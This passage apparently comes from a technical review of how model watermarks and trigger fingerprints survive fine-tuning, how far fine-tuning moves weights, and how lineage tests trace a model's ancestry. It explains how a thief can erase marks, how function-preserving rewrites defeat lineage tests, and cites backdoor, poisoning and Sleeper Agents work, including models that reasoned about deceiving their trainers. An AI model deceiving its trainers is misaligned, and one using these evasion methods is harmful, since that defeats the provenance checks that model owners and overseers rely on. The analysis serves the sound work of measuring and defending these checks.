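Setting p to 0 and holding the rise in loss fixed shows how much fine-tuning data a larger model needs to forget the same amount:

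F ∝ N^(α/β)

The exponent α/β therefore takes the place of b for general knowledge. The table gives the constants for six of the twelve kinds of text. E is 0.05 or 0.06 in every case.

| Fine-tuning text | α | β | A | B | α/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.81 | 0.48 | 218 | 368 | 1.7 |
| Maths exercises | 0.74 | 0.44 | 389 | 9,135 | 1.7 |
| GitHub code | 0.61 | 0.33 | 85 | 1,512 | 1.8 |
| European Parliament debates | 0.74 | 0.37 | 1,043 | 1,849 | 2.0 |
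| Enron emails | 0.46 | 0.19 | 51 | 1,560 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia | 0.53 | 0.10 | 239 | 287 | 5.3 |

Across all twelve, α/β ranges from 1.7 to 5.3, with a median of about 2.1. If models forgot marks in the same way, b would be about 2, and the ratio of removal computation to training computation would rise with model size. A model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data would need a hundred times as many removal tokens, which would make that ratio ten times as high.

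The formula predicts the loss well, but the exponent is less certain. R counts every token processed, whereas F counts only distinct tokens, and the models went through small datasets many times. The exponent also implies that the largest model would need about 570 times as much GitHub code as the smallest to forget as much, but the largest dataset (30 million tokens) was only 100 times the size of the smallest (300,000).

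Learning rates may also explain part of the difference. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned each model at a thirtieth of its peak pretraining rate. That peak was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones, so each step moved the weights of the larger models less.

### Forgetting and learning the new data

In contrast, the earlier *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-Tuning* (2023) reported that larger models forgot more. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) suggested that this was mostly because larger models learn the new data better.

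He fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with LoRA. To measure forgetting, he checked how much probability the fine-tuned model gave to the tokens that the original model would have chosen. Forgetting rose in a straight line as the loss on the new data fell:

forgetting = s − c × fine-tuning loss

For OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, c was 1.73 and s was 2.05. For recent news articles, c was 1.06 and s was 3.13. The line explained about 95% of the variation in forgetting for OpenOrca and 97% for the news articles. The number of trained parameters made little difference beyond its effect on the fine-tuning loss.

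That number refers to the size of the LoRA adapters. The model itself had 7 billion parameters throughout, so the experiment doesn't measure b. If the same line held for models of every size, b would be negative, because larger models usually reach a given loss in fewer tokens and so would forget sooner. But c and s could easily change with model size.

The conflict with Bethune and colleagues may come partly from how each group measured forgetting. A large model usually starts with higher test scores, so it can lose more points than a small one and still score higher afterwards.

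### The effect of longer pretraining

Larger models usually train on more data, which could affect R separately from the number of parameters. Bethune and colleagues trained all their models on roughly 100 tokens per parameter, so their formula can't separate the two effects.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 30 million parameters on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the same noise or fine-tuning raised its perplexity on web text.

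They explain this with a two-layer linear network, which learns the components of a task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a component of strength σₙ lowers the loss by σₙ². It also adds something that later noise can damage. If the network has width d and the noise in each weight has standard deviation γ, the extra damage is about 2dγ²σₙ. Learning the component therefore changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

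(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ

This is positive once the remaining components are weaker than 2dγ². From then on, training still improves the original network but makes the noisy one worse.

If marks become fragile in the same way, R falls as D rises, so R/D falls faster than it would if R stayed constant. This would lower b for models whose data grows with their size. However, the thief also has to keep the model useful, and a fragile model may need more repair after the attack.

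The effect outweighs the benefit of more training only in some heavily trained models. OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, performed worse after instruction tuning once its pretraining passed 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter version showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, about 430 per parameter. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer reported that more pretraining data reduced forgetting, so whether more pretraining increases or reduces forgetting may depend on how long the model has already trained, or on what researchers test.

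### Behaviour disappears before knowledge

A model can stop showing a behaviour long before it loses the knowledge behind it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its grammar rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but lost the ability to interpret those rules in text they read only after orders of magnitude more training.

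Suppressing the behaviour takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while losing the knowledge takes a number proportional to 1/η². At first, the training data push the weights in a consistent direction, so after t steps they have moved a distance proportional to ηt. Later, the weights drift mostly at random because each batch of data is slightly different. Random steps partly cancel out, so the distance is proportional to η√t.

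Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter model trained on mixed English and French text. When fine-tuned on English alone, it almost stopped writing French within 100 steps, or 3.3 million tokens, which is 0.1% of the 3.28 billion tokens in its pretraining. At that point, the model could recover its French almost immediately with more bilingual training. After 1,000 steps, relearning French took much longer, almost as long as for a model trained only on English.

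If an owner can only send prompts to the model, suppressing the behaviour is enough to defeat a trigger fingerprint. An owner with the weights might still find a trace, perhaps by testing whether the model relearns the secret answers unusually quickly. Luo and colleagues didn't study marks, so this is only a possibility.

Their analysis links the speed of suppression to the difference between the new data and the model's existing predictions:

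signal = p_new(y | x) − p_old(y | x)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that token y follows the text x in the original training data and in the fine-tuning data. Suppression takes fewer steps when the difference between them is larger. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, which suggests that b is 0 if the learning rate is the same for every model. The derivation covers only the start of fine-tuning in a simplified model. In Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, the two stages separated only in some cases.

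Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models. Bethune and colleagues lowered the peak rate by a factor of 3.3 as model size rose by a factor of 31, so the rate scaled roughly as N^(−0.35). If a thief scaled the rate in the same way and kept the batch size fixed, b would be about 0.35 for suppressing the behaviour and 0.7 for erasing the knowledge.

These values are rough, since they come from only two learning rates, and they may be too high. In the formula from Springer and colleagues, a given amount of noise in each weight does more damage in a wider network. If the same is true of fine-tuning, a larger model may forget just as quickly with smaller steps.

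### Backdoors in larger models

A trigger fingerprint works like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a secret input. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors could survive safety training and were most persistent in their largest models. This suggests that b is above 0 for that kind of training. The later fingerprint tests don't show the same pattern. The smaller Llama models kept more of their 1,024 fingerprints, and Chen and colleagues' counts show no clear trend. The difference may come from the behaviours being tested, because some of the backdoored models had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, while a fingerprint is usually just a short answer to a prompt.

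In 2025 Souly and colleagues reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed hardly depended on model size, even though the larger models trained on much more clean text.

The same result could support either a removal cost that doesn't depend on size or a b of 1. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model would have trained on 260 billion tokens, with an average of about a billion between poisoned documents. To learn the backdoor from so few examples, it probably had to retain some effect of each document until the next one arrived. Smaller models trained on less data, so the gaps were shorter. The effects may therefore have lasted longer in the larger models, roughly in proportion to the amount of training data.

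But the clean text between the poisoned documents didn't contain the trigger, so it may have done little to change the model's response to it. The experiment shows how well backdoors survive ordinary training, which doesn't reliably predict how well they survive deliberate attempts to remove them.

### From general knowledge to a mark

General knowledge and marks differ in ways that make α/β a poor estimate of b. A model can keep an ability while many of its individual answers change. After Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 on 6,400 examples from OpenOrca, the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice reasoning test fell from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as before to only 67.2% of the questions. A trigger fingerprint consists of particular answers, so it can disappear while the model's test scores barely change.

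The same model also lost some of its safety training. It refused 32 of 50 harmful requests before fine-tuning, and 16 after fine-tuning on about 4 million tokens of OpenOrca. Developers add refusal, like a fingerprint, after most of the training, although refusal covers far more prompts.

Having prompts unlike the fine-tuning data can also protect a mark. Nasery and colleagues found that fingerprints with random tokens as prompts survived fine-tuning better than those with English prompts and random answers. They suggest this is because Alpaca contains nothing like the random prompts, so training on it has little effect on how the model responds to them. If larger models keep their internal representations of unrelated inputs further apart, ordinary fine-tuning might disturb their marks less, and b would be above 0 for accidental loss.

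MEraser's mismatched answers produce a large signal in Luo and colleagues' formula, so this kind of attack can remove a mark without relying on accidental loss or waiting for the model to forget its general knowledge.

A thief removing a watermark wants the model to keep its general knowledge. Larger models lose that knowledge more slowly, so they may tolerate longer or more aggressive training before they need repair. The resistance to forgetting that gives general knowledge an exponent of about 2 could therefore make the watermark easier to remove.

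Mixing a little general web text into the fine-tuning helps the thief further. With the GitHub constants, setting p to 1% cuts the part of the forgetting that depends on model size to less than a fifth. In one run by Bethune and colleagues, this took only about 600,000 tokens of web text. A thief may not have the owner's original data, but public web text could be a reasonable substitute. It should preserve the model's general knowledge but not a trigger fingerprint, because it contains none of the secret prompts. Training on it also weakens text watermarks.

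The exponent for general knowledge would be more relevant to a mark that depends on the model's ordinary abilities, like the one Song and colleagues tried to build with SAME. If an attacker could erase such a mark only by making the model forget those abilities, b might be about 2. The ratio would then rise with model size, and the attack would also ruin the model.

### An estimate of b

For attacks on ordinary trigger fingerprints and text watermarks, b is probably between 0 and 0.5. Comparisons of marks across model sizes suggest a value near 0. MEraser's results give an upper limit of about a third, and the learning-rate argument gives 0.35 for suppressing a behaviour. The range extends to 0.5 because these comparisons have weaknesses and because backdoors persisted in the largest models that Hubinger and colleagues tested. None of the fingerprint or watermark comparisons included a model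 with more than 16 billion parameters, so applying this range to models with hundreds of billions is an extrapolation.

If b is in this range and training data grows in proportion to model size, the ratio falls by a factor of 3 to 10 for each tenfold increase in parameters. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Implied b | Ratio when N and D both grow tenfold |
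|---|---|---|
| Forgetting follows the line found by Kalajdzievski at every size, and larger models learn new data in fewer tokens | below 0 | falls by a factor of more than 10 |
| Size has no effect, but longer pretraining makes marks more fragile | below 0 | falls by a factor of more than 10 |
| The same amount of training erases the same share of marks at every size | 0 | falls by a factor of 10 |
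| The thief only suppresses the behaviour, using lower learning rates for larger models | 0.35 | falls by a factor of 4.5 |
| The thief erases the underlying knowledge, using lower learning rates for larger models | 0.7 | falls by a factor of 2 |
| A mark's lifetime in tokens grows in proportion to the training data | 1 | stays the same |
| Models forget marks as slowly as general knowledge | about 2 | rises by a factor of about 10 |

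## How far fine-tuning moves a model's weights

A training run can erase a mark while barely changing the model's weights. MEraser trained only two of the matrices in each attention layer, so most of the weights in its 7-billion-parameter models did not change. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, but a short run usually changes each one by only a few percent. Some lineage tests depend on these changes being small.

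### Ways to measure weight drift

The most common measure of drift is the relative Frobenius distance. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, defines it as

‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖

W is the original weight matrix, W′ is the fine-tuned one, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A distance of 0.01 means the typical change is about 1% of the typical weight.

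Cosine similarity treats each set of weights as one long list of numbers and compares the directions of the two lists:

cosine = (W · W′) / (‖W‖ ‖W′‖)

The cosine similarity between two models' lists of weights is 1 if the lists point the same way and close to 0 if the models are unrelated. Angular distance converts the cosine to an angle and divides by 180 degrees, which puts unrelated models about 0.5 apart. Neither measure responds much to small drift. If the change is at right angles to the original weights and d times their size, the cosine is 1/√(1 + d²), so a drift of 10% lowers it only to 0.995.

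The share of weights changed is the fraction that fine-tuning moves by more than some small threshold. It doesn't measure how far they moved.

### What the optimiser allows

Most language models train with an optimiser called Adam or a close variant. At each step, it changes a weight by about

η · m / √v

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. Since m is rarely much larger than √v, a weight moves by roughly η at most, however large its gradient.

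At a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight can move by about 0.01 in 1,000 steps if every step goes the same way. That is 50% of the size of a typical weight, which is around 0.02. If the directions are random, the typical movement is only √1,000 × 0.00001, or about 0.00032, which is 1.6% of a typical weight.

In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) measured a change close to the random estimate. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions for about 1,840 steps, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.00002 and then fell. The change had a Frobenius norm of 10.4, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.00055 per weight across the roughly 358 million attention and feed-forward weights. For this schedule, the random estimate is about 0.0005 and the limit is about 0.018.

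The distance also grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps. When Altaf trained the same model on code for 2.7 times as many steps, the weights moved 1.6 times as far. But the random estimate doesn't fit every model. SmolLM2-360M has fewer weights than Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the same instruction training moved it further, with a norm of 14.9.

The same arithmetic roughly estimates how far weights drift in a removal run. In the shorter web-text run by Gloaguen and colleagues, the learning rate rose from near zero to 0.00001 over 500 steps. If they used Adam, no weight could have moved much more than 0.0025, and a weight taking steps in random directions would have moved about 0.00013, or 0.6% of a typical weight's size. That run cut the detection rate of the distilled green-list watermark from 99% to 35%.

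GaussMark is an even clearer case, because its noise had a standard deviation of 0.018. The 500 fine-tuning steps could have removed at most about a seventh of a typical noise value, and probably removed under 1%, yet detection fell from 99% to 48%. The training must have offset the noise's effect on the model's text but left nearly all of the noise in the weights. An owner with both the original weights and the stolen file could find the noise by subtracting one from the other.

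### Measured drift

Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, made some of the early measurements on BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters. They fine-tuned it for eight language tasks and found angular distances of 0.001 to 0.027 from the original weights, so even the largest change was under five degrees. The longest run had 157 times as many steps as the shortest and moved the weights about 27 times as far. Distance therefore grew faster than the square root of the number of steps, which would have given 12.5 times, but much more slowly than the number of steps itself.

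Altaf measured the drift between released models and the versions they came from. The table gives relative Frobenius distances.

| Model | Further training | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | Instruction version | 8.1% |
| SmolLM2 360M | Instruction version | 7.6% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Instruction version | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Instruction version | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instruction version | 1.2% |
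| Qwen3 0.6B | Post-trained version | 12.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | Post-trained version | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Preference training, after fine-tuning | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Reinforcement learning, after preference training | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Code specialist | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Code specialist | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Maths specialist | 156% |

The instruction versions have moved further than a short removal run would move them, but their cosines with their base models are still at least 0.99. The code and maths specialists trained on far more data, and their cosines are only 0.20 to 0.60. Heavy training probably also explains why Llemma, a maths model, lay further from Llama 2 than unrelated models did.

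Training on a specialised subject doesn't always move a model's weights that far. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, 2025) compared medical versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 with the models they came from and found consistently high cosine similarity. In the Qwen family, the medical version had changed far less than the code and maths versions.

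Even the same measure can give different values for the same model. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) reports a relative distance of 0.085% for the preference-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, which is about a fifth of Altaf's figure. The gap may be because Altaf left out the embeddings and averaged over individual matrices, whereas Shiromani divided by the norm of the whole model.

Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, measured the norms of weight matrices rather than the distance between the original and updated weights. In Llama 2 7B, the norm of the updated matrices rose after continued training on 20 billion tokens of Python and after either full or LoRA fine-tuning on 110,000 programming questions and answers.

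Random drift would also make the norm rise, since a random change to millions of weights is almost at right angles to the original weight vector. A drift of d, as a fraction of the original norm, multiplies the norm by about √(1 + d²). The weights can therefore move considerably while the norm stays nearly constant, since a 10% drift raises it by only 0.5%.

LoRA usually moves the weights less than full fine-tuning does. *NormTune* (2026) found substantially smaller changes with LoRA and two similar methods, especially in the earlier layers, even with fairly large adapters.

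### Why some relative changes look so large

In *TopoTuner*, Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues (2026) report changes that seem to contradict these small distances. They fine-tuned three models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for about 2,800 steps and counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.000001.

| Model | Peak learning rate | Weights changed | Mean relative change |
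|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00002 | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00002 | 27.5% | 26.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.000005 | 31.5% | 25.6% |

For Llama, the random estimate is a drift of about 3%, far below 26%. Much of the difference comes from the way Erol and colleagues calculate the mean. They divide each weight's change by that weight's own original size and then average the results:

mean relative change = average of |w′ − w| / |w|

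Weights close to zero can dominate this average. Suppose 99 weights have a size of 0.02, one has a size of 0.000001, and all of them move by 0.0002. The large weights each change by 1% and the tiny one by 20,000%, so the mean relative change is 201%. The relative Frobenius distance is only 1%, because it compares the total change with the total size.

Model weights cluster around zero, so a large model has many tiny weights, and even a small change to a tiny weight is a large relative change. A mean relative change of 26% is therefore compatible with a Frobenius distance of a few percent. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) found that small weights tend to have larger gradients during fine-tuning, which could raise the mean relative change further, although Adam's scaling cancels much of the difference in gradient size.

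### Updates lost to rounding

The share of weights changed can also mislead, because it depends on the number format used to store them. Many training programs use bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step adds 0.00001 to a weight of that size, the result rounds back to the old value. Each new step then starts from that same value, so even 1,000 such steps in the same direction leave the weight unchanged.

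Altaf reported having this problem in his first round of experiments, where he stored the weights in bf16 and 77% to 98% of them never changed. When he repeated the work with weights stored in a 32-bit format, using bf16 only for the calculations, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

Shiromani worked out that, with a learning rate of η, bf16 freezes any weight larger than a cutoff between 256η and 512η. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, these made up 99% of the weights at a learning rate of 0.0000005, 90% to 91% at 0.000005 and 36% to 46% at 0.00005. At the two lower rates, the same training with a 32-bit copy of the weights moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far.

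Rounding probably explains the low shares of changed weights in the *TopoTuner* table too. A single step at a learning rate of 0.00002 is twenty times the threshold for counting a weight as changed, so nearly all of Llama's weights should have passed it. Erol and colleagues list the training precision as bf16 but don't mention a 32-bit copy of the weights. Without one, rounding would erase the updates to all but the smaller weights, which would also help explain the high mean relative change.

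Saving a finished model in bf16 can also erase small weight changes. Shiromani repeated OLMo 2's preference training with 32-bit weights and rounded them to bf16 only at the end. About 48% of the weights were unchanged from before the training, the same share as in the released model. In this run, the rounding hid changes that had built up during training but did not stop the training from working.

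A durability test can mislead if it fine-tunes the marked model in pure bf16 at a low learning rate. Most of the weights can't move under those conditions, and the mark may survive for that reason alone. A thief who keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights could remove the mark with the same number of tokens, but would need more memory.

### Why a small change can have a large effect

The effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. Shiromani compared trained updates with random changes of the same size, using KL divergence to measure how far each one shifted the model's predictions. For a small change Δ to the weights,

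KL ≈ ½ Var(JΔ)

where JΔ is the resulting change in the scores of the possible next tokens, and the variance is weighted by their original probabilities. Dividing the KL for the trained update by the KL for a random one gives what Shiromani calls leverage.

Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo-3-7B had a leverage of 5.4 to 5.7. For preference training, leverage ranged from 378 in Zephyr-7B to 22,570 in Tülu-3-8B. Long stretches of Olmo-3's original training had a leverage slightly below 1, so they changed its predictions no more than random movement would have. In most of the controlled fine-tuning runs, leverage fell as the model moved further from its starting point, so the earliest movement had the most effect for its size. Shiromani didn't test watermarks, but this pattern fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that a behaviour can disappear early in fine-tuning, while the training steps still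 point in similar directions.

Changing the wrong weights may have almost no effect. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) compared LoRA training on selected parameters of Qwen2.5 models with training on random subsets. The random subsets moved about as far as the selected parameters, but the models' predictions hardly changed.

Altaf added random changes across the whole of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of its real post-training update, which was about 13% of the size of the weights. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the real post-trained version scored 64.5%. A thief trying to hide a watermark under random noise of that size would probably ruin the model.

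### Whether larger models drift less

Three model families in Altaf's table suggest that fine-tuning moves larger models less, relative to the size of their weights. In SmolLM2, the distance falls from 8.1% to 6.2% as the model grows about thirteenfold. In Qwen3, it falls from 12.7% to 8.4% over a similar range, and in Qwen2.5, from 7.8% to 1.2% as the parameter count only triples.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the developers may have used different data, learning rates and amounts of training for each model. The drop in Qwen2.5 is so steep that a difference in training is a more likely cause than size. The code-specialized models show no drop, with 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

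The optimiser arithmetic gives no direct reason for drift to depend on the number of parameters. The random estimate of relative drift is

η√t / typical weight size

where t is the number of steps. Developers often choose a lower η for a larger model, which reduces drift. But a common way of initialising networks makes the weights smaller as the layers get wider. With the uniform initialisation that Radiya-Dixit and Wang used as a reference, a typical weight is 0.021 at a width of 768 and would be 0.009 at a width of 4,096. If trained weights kept that pattern, the same steps would produce more relative drift in the wider model.

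Shiromani used the same recipes on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, but compared their leverage rather than how far the same amount of training moved their weights. At the same relative distance, supervised fine-tuning had four to six times as much leverage in the larger model, and preference training had 1.1 to 2.7 times as much. Each setting was run only once at 7 billion parameters. If random changes affect both models equally, the larger one could move half as far during supervised fine-tuning and still change its predictions as much as the smaller one. Less movement in a large model's weights would therefore be poor evidence that its watermark had survived.

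## Tracing a model's ancestry from its weights, and what hiding it costs

Further training can erase a watermark while leaving the model's weights close to where they started, so the owner may still be able to show where the model came from. A lineage test compares two models' weights and estimates how likely their similarity would be if the developers had started from separate random weights. The test also works on models that were never watermarked.

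### A test with exact probabilities

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test the null hypothesis that the weights of two models are statistically independent. They treat only the initial weights as random. The training data, their order and every other choice are part of a fixed procedure that turns initial weights into final ones. Two models are therefore independent if they started from separate random weights, even if they were trained on the same text or one was trained to imitate the other. They are dependent if one descends from the other or both descend from a third model.

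The test works because the hidden units in a feed-forward layer have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with the weights going in and out of them, leaves the model's output unchanged. Every order is equally likely at initialisation. Common optimisers such as Adam apply the same rule to each unit, so starting with the units in another order would have produced the same trained network with its units in that order.

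A tester can therefore make fair comparison copies of model A without training anything:

1. Measure the similarity between A and B.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat this for T shuffled copies.
4. Count how many of the copies resemble B at least as closely as the real A does.

If A and B are independent, A's real order is one more random order, so the chance that it beats all T copies is 1/(T + 1). With 99 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01.

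The guarantee depends on how A was initialised and trained but assumes nothing about B, so an owner testing a suspect model doesn't have to trust whoever supplied it. The supplier can still hide a real relationship, but can't make an unrelated model look related more often than the p-value allows.

Comparison with shuffled copies can also identify a descendant that raw distance would miss. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Llemma was further from Llama 2 than three unrelated models were. But Llemma is closer to Llama 2 with the units in their real order than in any of 99 shuffled orders, which gives a p-value of 0.01.

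### Matching the hidden units

Getting a p-value of one in a billion would require about a billion shuffled copies, so Zhu and colleagues developed a faster version. They represent each hidden unit by its row in one of the layer's weight matrices, or by its activity on a set of inputs. They compare every unit in A with every unit in B by cosine similarity, then find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

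If B descends from A, unit 1 should match unit 1, unit 2 should match unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the matching is a random shuffle. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the matching comes to the original order:

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of hidden units and π(i) is the position in B of the unit that matches unit i in A. A perfect match gives r = 1. For unrelated models, r averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√(h − 1), or about 0.01 for a layer with 10,000 units. In a layer of that size, a correlation of 0.1 would be ten standard deviations above the average for unrelated models.

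Each layer gives its own p-value. Shuffling the units in one layer has no effect on the order in another, so the p-values are independent when the models are. Fisher's method combines them by adding up their logarithms:

−2 Σ ln p

Under the null hypothesis, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per layer. Combining 32 layers can give far stronger evidence than any single layer.

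### Llemma and Miqu

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, or 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the matching tests gave p-values of at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent at full precision. The p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the theory predicts.

Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama is descended from Llama 2, but its next-token predictions differ more from Llama 2's than those of Amber, an unrelated model, do.

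Llemma is a hard case because it descends from Llama 2 through CodeLlama. Zhu and colleagues count 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. MEraser's longest run, at 512 tokens per sample, used about 11 million tokens to erase a trigger fingerprint. Llemma's further training used roughly 70,000 times as many, and its ancestry was still obvious.

This comparison doesn't test deliberate concealment, since Llemma's developers were trying to build a good maths model. But it means that hiding a model's ancestry through ordinary further training would take a great deal of compute, if it worked at all.

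The test also works on larger models. Miqu, the 70-billion-parameter model that leaked from Mistral, matched Llama 2 70B with a p-value at the same numerical limit. Two other 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Palmyra-Fin, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether similar training could create a false match. They trained two OLMo models with 7 billion parameters on the same dataset, but with different random initialisations and data orders, and compared them after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The tests with exact guarantees gave p-values from 0.06 to 0.93, so none would have produced a false match at the usual 5% threshold.

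### Why ancestry survives so much training

Each of a descendant's units only has to resemble its counterpart in the original model more than it resembles any other unit. Chance resemblances are weak in a wide network, so the match doesn't have to be very close.

Suppose each unit has 4,096 incoming weights. If two units' weights are independent random numbers, their cosine similarity is typically within about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, of zero. Among 10,000 such comparisons, the highest would be around 0.06. The specialist code and maths models that had drifted furthest in Altaf's measurements still had cosines of 0.20 to 0.60 with their base models. Real units are not completely random, so the gap between these cosines and chance similarity will be smaller in practice, but a model can still drift a lot before the gap closes.

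A very small change to the weights, in the right direction, can remove a watermark. To hide a model's ancestry by training alone, however, a thief would have to change thousands of units in every layer until they no longer resembled their counterparts in the original model.

Ancestry should be harder to hide in wider models, because chance resemblances shrink as one over the square root of the width. Nobody has measured how much training would hide it, so the removal cost ratio for ancestry is unknown at every size. Llemma suggests that the ratio is above 37.5% for ordinary training in a 7-billion-parameter model.

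### Other traces of a model's origin

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) describe another lineage test in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They calculate the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices in every layer, which gives four curves running from the first layer to the last. They rescale each curve to the same mean and spread, then measure how strongly the curves from two models correlate.

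The curves barely changed when NVIDIA fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to make Nemotron. They stayed similar when the Qwen team converted a 1.8-billion-parameter dense model into a mixture-of-experts model, a process called upcycling. The method is very easy to apply, but it reduces each matrix of millions of weights to one number.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Their score for broad comparisons starts from the square root of the sum of the squared singular values:

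√(Σ σᵢ²)

This is the Frobenius norm, the same measure of size used for weight drift. When the weights average close to zero, the norm equals their standard deviation times a constant, so the score is closely related to Yoon and colleagues' curves, though it also covers the feed-forward matrices. In Chen and colleagues' tests on more than 110 pairs of models, the score separated unrelated models from models in the same series more clearly than the attention curves did. A second measure, based on the directions of the singular vectors, distinguishes between descendants of the same base model.

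In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) trace SeedPrint's signal to initialisation. When they fed random text to an untrained GPT-2 with 1.2 billion parameters, it chose the same next token up to 10.2% of the time. A uniform choice from its vocabulary of about 50,000 would pick each token about 0.002% of the time. The most frequent token changed with the random seed.

The feed-forward layers use activation functions that treat positive and negative numbers differently. These functions push the internal states for unrelated inputs in a common direction, which depends on the random seed. Attention strengthens the effect by averaging over tokens.

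SeedPrint feeds random inputs to two models and finds the dimensions of their final hidden states that are unusually high in both. It then tests whether the two models' values in those dimensions are correlated across inputs. Small models still matched their own initialisations after training on about 10 billion tokens, with p-values below 0.01, while models from other seeds did not match even after identical training. The method also identified three descendants of Llama 2 7B that had trained on 5 million to 1.8 billion further tokens, with p-values below 10⁻⁴⁰.

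Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the matrices that lead into and out of each block. Training gives this product, M, a strong component along its diagonal, but independent models develop it too, so they subtract the average of the diagonal:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) · I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the model's width and I is the identity matrix. The subtraction leaves what is specific to one model and its relatives. In small GPT-2 models, it cut the false similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

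The score separated every related pair from every unrelated one in two benchmarks, and it correctly classified three descendants of Llama 2 and seven unrelated models. But the strength of the evidence depends on how many unrelated models the tester has for comparison. With n of them, the method only guarantees a p-value of at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.125 for seven. Zhu and colleagues' shuffled copies avoid this limit because the tester can make as many as needed.

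### Rewriting the weights without changing the model

These results all come from models whose developers left the hidden structure unchanged. A thief can apply a function-preserving rewrite, which changes the model's weights but not its outputs. Shuffling the hidden units defeats the matching test, because the test relies on units staying in their original positions.

Zhu and colleagues list six rewrites for models like Llama. A thief can shuffle the hidden units or the dimensions of the embeddings, rotate the embeddings or the attention queries and keys, replace the scaling factors in the normalisation layers, and rescale the feed-forward matrices. Each change needs a compensating change elsewhere. If R is a rotation, for example,

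(xR)(RᵀW) = xW

so the rotated input and the rotated matrix give the original result.

HuRef was designed to withstand some of these rewrites, but combining a rotation with new normalisation factors defeats it. The table compares several models with Llama 2 7B. HuRef's three scores are near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. In the p-value columns, "tiny" means at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

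| Model | HuRef scores | Matching test | Aligned test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5, a descendant | 0.99 to 1.00 | tiny | tiny |
| Vicuna 1.5, rewritten | 0.09 to 0.16 | 0.69 | tiny |
| Llama 2 itself, rewritten | 0.08 to 0.10 | 0.52 | tiny |
| AmberChat, unrelated | −0.01 to 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

After the rewrite, neither HuRef nor the matching test could tell that Llama 2 was Llama 2.

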